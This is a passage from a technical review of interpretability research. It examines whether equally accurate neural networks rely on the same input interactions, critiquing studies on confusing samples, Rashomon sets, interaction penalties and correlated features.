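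To test this, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, in a second experiment, made small adversarial changes to the inputs. In both cases, the changes in the interactions formed a spindle. The fitted spindle grew with the disturbance, while the decay-shaped part changed little. The method can evidently detect added noise, but interactions that fail to generalise may not all behave like noise. For example, a network could use a low-order interaction to memorise a wrong label because of one unusual patch.

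Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes describe a general trend and don't show whether any particular interaction generalises. For example, some single-patch effects in the two VGG networks had no match, while about a third of the strength in groups of six patches was matched.

### Comparing interactions of the same order

Low-order interactions are easier to match because there are fewer possible groups and less accumulated noise. They are also easier to learn. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, analyse what happens to an interaction when its input varies slightly. In the simplest case, an effect with an average of 1 has a variance of

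$$\left(1+\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2\right)^k-1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the variation and $\tau$ is the distance from the input to the baseline. If $\sigma$ is half of $\tau$, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single variable and about 1.7 for a group of six. The large group will often push in opposite directions on similar examples, which makes it difficult to learn.

Sharing and generalisation would therefore both decline with order even if shared interactions generalised no better than unshared ones of the same order. Comparing interactions of the same order would remove this common cause. Researchers could adapt the third-network test suggested for joint extraction. They would divide the salient pairs in network A into those shared with network B and those not shared, then count how many in each set also appear in network C, trained on separate data. The two sets should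 contain effects of similar strength, because stronger effects are more likely to pass C's threshold.

If 60 percent of the shared pairs appeared in C but only 30 percent of the unshared pairs did, sharing would predict generalisation beyond what order (the number of inputs in an interaction) explains. If 45 percent of both kinds appeared in C, the apparent link between sharing and generalisation would come mostly from small groups being easier to match and learn. Repeating the comparison for groups of three, four and more inputs would show whether the result depends on order.

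A and C might also agree because they share an architecture and a masking method. Zhang and colleagues hide an image patch by overwriting its features in an early layer, but nearby features can still contain some information about its pixels. Two VGG-16 networks may retain similar information and respond to it similarly. Researchers could check this by using a ResNet as network C and hiding pixels instead of features. If the advantage of shared pairs disappeared, it probably came from the common architecture or masking. If it remained, a pattern in the data would be the more likely source, although that pattern could still be an accident of how the images were collected.

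## Where equally accurate networks rely on different interactions

Networks share fewer of their high-order interactions, which involve large groups of input variables, than of their low-order ones. The high-order interactions may also appear on different inputs in each network. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a *confusing sample* for a network as an input on which the network depends on many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancel. Networks of similar accuracy had largely different confusing samples, and the difference seemed to come mainly from the low layers, which process the input first.

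### Confusing samples

To identify confusing samples, Zhang and colleagues calculate the average order of the interactions on each input. If $J_k$ is the total absolute effect of all interactions of order $k$, the average is

$$\eta=\frac{\sum_k k\,J_k}{\sum_k J_k}.$$

If an input's interactions have a total strength of 8 at order 1 and 2 at order 6, their average order, weighted by strength, is 2. The measure doesn't account for cancellation because the researchers rarely found high-order interactions that didn't cancel.

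They then plotted each test input's average order in one network against its average order in the other. If two networks have the same confusing samples, the points should lie near the diagonal. The image networks were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The text network was BERT-Tiny, trained on film reviews. "Low layers" means the first 9 layers of a ResNet or the first block of BERT-Tiny.

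| What differed | What the networks had in common | Networks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of all layers | Architecture, data | ResNets | Mostly far from the diagonal |
| Low layers | Architecture, data, starting values of high layers | ResNet-56, BERT-Tiny | Mostly far from the diagonal |
| Training data | Architecture, low layers, starting values of high layers | ResNet-56, BERT-Tiny | Closer |
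| Starting values of high layers | Architecture, low layers, data | ResNet-56, BERT-Tiny | Closer |
| Architecture of high layers | Low layers, data | ResNet-56 with ResNet-32 | Closer |

For the third row, they trained the two networks on separate sets of 1,000 images or 2,000 reviews. They also varied how many layers two ResNets shared. Sharing only the first layer made the average orders similar, even with different training images.

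The evidence consists of scatter plots, with no correlation coefficients and no count of the confusing samples that two networks share. Zhang and colleagues describe the sets of confusing samples as "completely different", which would be surprising, because even if each network's set were a random tenth of the images, two networks would still share about a tenth of their confusing samples. Points can lie far from the diagonal even when both networks rank the images identically, if one network has a higher average order on every image. A rank correlation would avoid that problem.

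Measurement error could account for some of the scatter too. For each image, the method uses ten patches chosen at random from a grid of 25, so another choice of patches could give a different average order. If the measurement errors in the two networks are independent, the correlation between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A\,r_B},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between repeated measurements on each network alone. If both are 0.5, two networks with exactly the same confusing samples would show a correlation of only 0.5. Repeating the measurement on one network would also reveal disagreement caused by the extraction itself.

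A more serious problem is that, as in the earlier VGG-16 comparison, Zhang and colleagues hide features inside the network instead of pixels or words. Here they hide features after the low layers, so when two networks share those layers, hiding a patch removes the same information from both. When the low layers differ, the same patch contains different features in each network. Shared low layers would therefore make the average orders more similar even if they had no special influence on what the networks learn. Hiding pixels in every comparison would remove this effect.

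This problem may affect the result for a single shared layer less. If the masking still took place after the ninth layer, the image had already passed through eight separately trained layers, so the hidden features were no longer identical across networks. In that case, this result would be the strongest evidence that early layers matter.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the influence of low layers to their random starting values, which they argue are hard to change through training. But they copied the low layers in these experiments from well-trained networks, so the experiments test whether the final values of the low layers matter, not whether those values come from the random start. A direct test would give two networks the same random values in the first layer and then train every layer. The networks in these comparisons were also trained adversarially, which may have reduced their dependence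 on large groups, so ordinary training might give different results.

Zhang and colleagues compared confusing samples with hard samples, the inputs with the highest average loss during training. They mislabeled 27 images to ensure that some samples would be hard. The two sets overlapped considerably, but some hard images had only a few interactions, and the networks classified some confusing images with high confidence. Two networks could therefore fail on the same images and still have different confusing samples. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that capable language models make similar mistakes.

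### A common core with different large groups

Two networks can have high overlap even if different samples confuse them. Suppose that networks A and B have the same small groups on two images, with a total strength of 10 and an average order of 1.5. On the first image, only A also has large groups of order 7, with a total strength of 5. On the second, only B does.

| Image | Network with large groups | Average order in A | Average order in B | Shared part of A's strength | Shared part of B's strength |
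|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.3 | 1.5 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | B | 1.5 | 3.3 | 100% | 67% |

Across many such images, the average orders in A and B would be negatively correlated, even though the networks always share at least two thirds of their interaction strength.

Two networks can also have the same average order without sharing any interactions. If A classifies a face by its nose and left eye together, and B by its chin and forehead together, both have an average order of 2. Similar average orders in networks with the same first layer therefore don't show that the networks share interactions.

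The two VGG-16 networks in the previous section only partly fit the idea of a common core, because their overlap in large groups, though lower, could still be well above chance. To confirm the idea, researchers would need to measure average order and overlap on the same images in the same networks. If the idea is right, then on images that are confusing only for network A, the overlap in small groups should stay well above chance, while A's large groups should match B's no more often than random groups of the same order.

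Training many networks would also show how much the image itself determines whether a network finds it confusing. Suppose that, for each of 20 networks, 10 percent of the images are confusing. If those images are random and independent for each network, about 12 percent of the images will be confusing for none of the networks, and only about 1 percent will be confusing for six or more. If it depends entirely on the image, 90 percent will be confusing for none and 10 percent for all 20. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

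### Common and rare features

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, found a similar division with a different method. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the networks averaged 84.5 percent accuracy. Their "interaction tensor" lists which features appear in which networks and images, so it doesn't measure interactions between inputs. Each feature is one of the 50 main patterns of activity (principal components) in a network's last layer before the output. Features from two networks count as the same if their strengths are closely correlated across the test images.

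The 20 networks had 1,000 features, which formed 680 clusters. There would have been 50 clusters if all the networks had learned the same features, and 1,000 if they had shared none. On average, a feature appeared in only about 1.5 networks. A few features were much more common, both in the networks and in the images. Images that some of the networks misclassified contained more of the rare features.

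Jiang and colleagues conclude that a network is more likely to learn a feature that appears in more images. The correlation is strong, but the way they count features probably exaggerates it. They count a feature as present in an image if it is strong enough in any of the networks that have it. If a feature is strong enough on 10 percent of images in each of ten networks, the combined figure is 10 percent if the networks agree perfectly and 65 percent if they are independent. A feature found in many networks therefore tends to look more frequent in the images. Measuring its frequency in each network separately would correct for this.

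Pairs of networks with many features in common reliably made many of the same mistakes. Pairs with few in common varied widely in how many mistakes they shared, and some still made similar ones. The same held in a comparison of more than 20 architectures, except that pairs with the fewest common features mostly made different mistakes.

These results support the idea that networks share a core of interactions and differ in the rest, but they also suggest that the image matters more than Zhang and colleagues allow. If an unusual photograph contains many rare features, each network has probably learned a different few of them. The photograph could then confuse many networks, though the large groups involved would differ from one network to another.

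### Interaction scores among equally accurate models

Researchers call the set of models that perform almost as well as a good reference model a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$, $f^*$ is the reference model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase in loss, the set contains every model of a given type with

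$$L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon.$$

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measured how much interactions vary within such a set. Their score for variables $i$ and $j$ is

$$L_{ij}-L_i-L_j+L,$$

where $L$ is the loss on intact data and each subscript marks a variable whose values they have shuffled among the examples. This is the alternating sum from the AND formula, applied to the loss over a whole dataset instead of the output on one input. All the other variables stay visible, so the score also includes any larger groups that contain both $i$ and $j$.

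They illustrate the problem with the two formulas for the roots of a quadratic equation, which differ only in the sign before the square root. For $x^2+bx+c=0$ with $b=-3$ and $c=-4$, one formula returns 4 and the other −1. With baselines of 0, the AND interactions are:

| Formula | $b$ alone | $c$ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger root | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Smaller root | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Both formulas are error-free, and their pair effects have opposite signs. But the formulas also give different answers, so they are two correct solutions to a loosely defined task rather than an example of two networks making the same predictions for different reasons.

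Li and colleagues' main experiment used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. They started from a small neural network and found other models whose loss was at most 0.05 higher. To find them, they searched for factors by which they could multiply the inputs without exceeding that limit, changed the weights deliberately, or trained with new random seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for 3 of the 15 pairs of variables.

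| Pair | Rescaled inputs | Changed weights | New seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and prior offences | −0.0012 to 0.0020 | −0.00017 to 0.00014 | −0.000010 to 0.000012 |
| Prior offences and juvenile crime | −0.0068 to 0.0026 | −0.00019 to 0.00022 | −0.000021 to 0.000019 |
| Gender and current charge | −0.0136 to 0.0037 | −0.00035 to 0.00021 | −0.000020 to 0.000016 |

Li and colleagues present the wide ranges in the first column as an advantage of their search. The last column is more relevant for comparing independently trained networks, and its ranges are 77 to 479 times narrower. Equally accurate networks can rely on very different interactions, but independent training produced little of that variation here.

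With new seeds, every pair still has both positive and negative scores, so the networks don't agree on the direction of any of these interactions. The largest interaction is only 0.000025, or 0.05 percent of the tolerated loss, but a relative threshold could still count these tiny differences as disagreement.

A follow-up paper, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* by Li, Deng and Barnard, recommends that a search return a small set of models with diverse explanations. Such a search is useful for finding which explanations are possible among accurate models, but it gives a poor estimate of how much two ordinary networks differ because it is designed to find unusual ones.

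### Removing interactions without losing accuracy

Another way to find out how many interactions accuracy requires is to penalise them during training. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, does this by taking two examples, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and swapping the value of one variable between them. If $x'$ and $\tilde x'$ are the examples after the swap, the interaction is

$$Q=f(x)-f(x')-f(\tilde x')+f(\tilde x).$$

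This equals the AND interaction between the swapped variable and all the other variables treated as a single variable, with $\tilde x$ as the baseline. The penalty is the average of $Q^2$ times a chosen weight.

On California house prices, a weak penalty reduced the average $Q^2$ by 91 percent, from 0.855 to 0.073, while the test error rose by only 2 percent, from 0.370 to 0.378. Because $Q$ is squared in this average, the typical interaction was more than three times as strong without the penalty, yet the networks predicted prices almost equally well. On a smaller dataset about wine, a moderate penalty reduced the error from 0.480 to 0.454, with improvement on all ten random seeds, so some of the interactions in the unpenalised networks were evidently harmful.

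Di Cecco also checked whether the variables with the strongest interactions early in training still had the strongest ones under the penalty. Across four datasets with five seeds each, the rank correlation averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. The strength of an interaction in an ordinary network therefore only weakly indicates whether the task needs it. The networks were small and trained on tabular data, and the study didn't measure how many interactions networks trained from different seeds shared.

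Latitude and longitude initially had the strongest interactions, but the penalty reduced their average $Q^2$ more than a thousandfold. Di Cecco suggests that the network found a nearly equivalent function without them. Another possible reason is that the swaps can create locations where there are no houses. For example, combining San Diego's latitude with San Francisco's longitude gives a point in the Pacific Ocean. Changing the network's prediction there can change the measured interaction without reducing accuracy.

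### Correlated inputs

The same problem arises whenever inputs are correlated. Suppose that two features are always either both 0 or both 1 in the data, and that the correct outputs are 0 and 2. All of these functions are then perfectly accurate:

| Function | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
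| $2(x_1\vee x_2)$ | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The effects are AND interactions at $(1,1)$ with baselines of 0. Calculating them requires the network's outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, two inputs that never occur in the data. If those outputs are $s$ and $t$, the effects are $s$, $t$ and $2-s-t$. A network can be accurate on the data with any values of $s$ and $t$, and more data of the same kind wouldn't constrain them.

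Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation has nearly the same result. Let $q$ be the fraction of examples in which the two features differ, with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally common and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally common. If a model's outputs may differ from the correct ones by a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$, its pair effect can differ from the correct one by up to

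$$2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{q(1-q)}}.$$

| Examples in which the features differ | Largest possible error in the pair effect, $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 6.3 |

When there is a difference in 1 percent of examples, the permitted error is as large as the change in output from 0 to 2. Neighbouring image patches are correlated in this way, as are words that usually appear together. Larger groups are more affected because many of their masked versions are unlike anything in the data. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) also found that adding redundant but useful features enlarges the set of nearly equally accurate models.

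The training procedure then determines which function a network learns. Take a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, trained by gradient descent on the perfectly correlated data. The two inputs are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If both start at 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 0.6 and −0.2, they end at 1.4 and 0.6. However long training lasts, the model's interactions still depend on its random starting weights, although these have no effect on its final accuracy. Conversely, two networks can learn the same interactions because they had similar starting weights or the same bias towards simple functions, even where other interactions would fit the data equally well.

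Models that agree on predictions can also differ in their explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that predicted the same class. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of the variables by Shapley value had a correlation below 0.5. Interactions determine Shapley values, so models with different Shapley values must have different interactions if the masking is the same. However, much of the disagreement was between tree-based and linear models, and a linear model can't represent interactions. Predicting the same class is also a loose requirement, because one model may be 51 percent confident and the other 99 percent.

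Thackshanaramana argues that two tree-based models with the same predictions will have the same Shapley values given enough data, because both approach the same function. The two-feature example is a counterexample when masking creates feature combinations that never occur, because two models can approach the same outputs on all real data and still differ on those combinations.

Filling in hidden features with values that fit the visible ones would remove this disagreement, but it would also hide differences between the models. If $x_1$ is visible and equal to 1, the method would also set $x_2$ to 1, so every function in the table would return 2. If $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common, hiding both features gives an average output of 1. All four functions then have an effect of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, including $2x_1$, which doesn't use $x_2$. The overlap would be 100 percent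 because the two features carry the same information, even though the functions use them differently.

Researchers could test the explanation by training pairs of networks with and without extra examples in which the correlated features differ, then extracting their interactions with the same fixed baseline. In the two-feature case, raising the share of such examples from 1 to 10 percent reduces the largest possible error in the pair effect from 2.0 to 0.7. If correlation was the main cause of the disagreement, the pairs trained with the extra examples should have much more similar interactions, even if their accuracy on ordinary test data barely changes.
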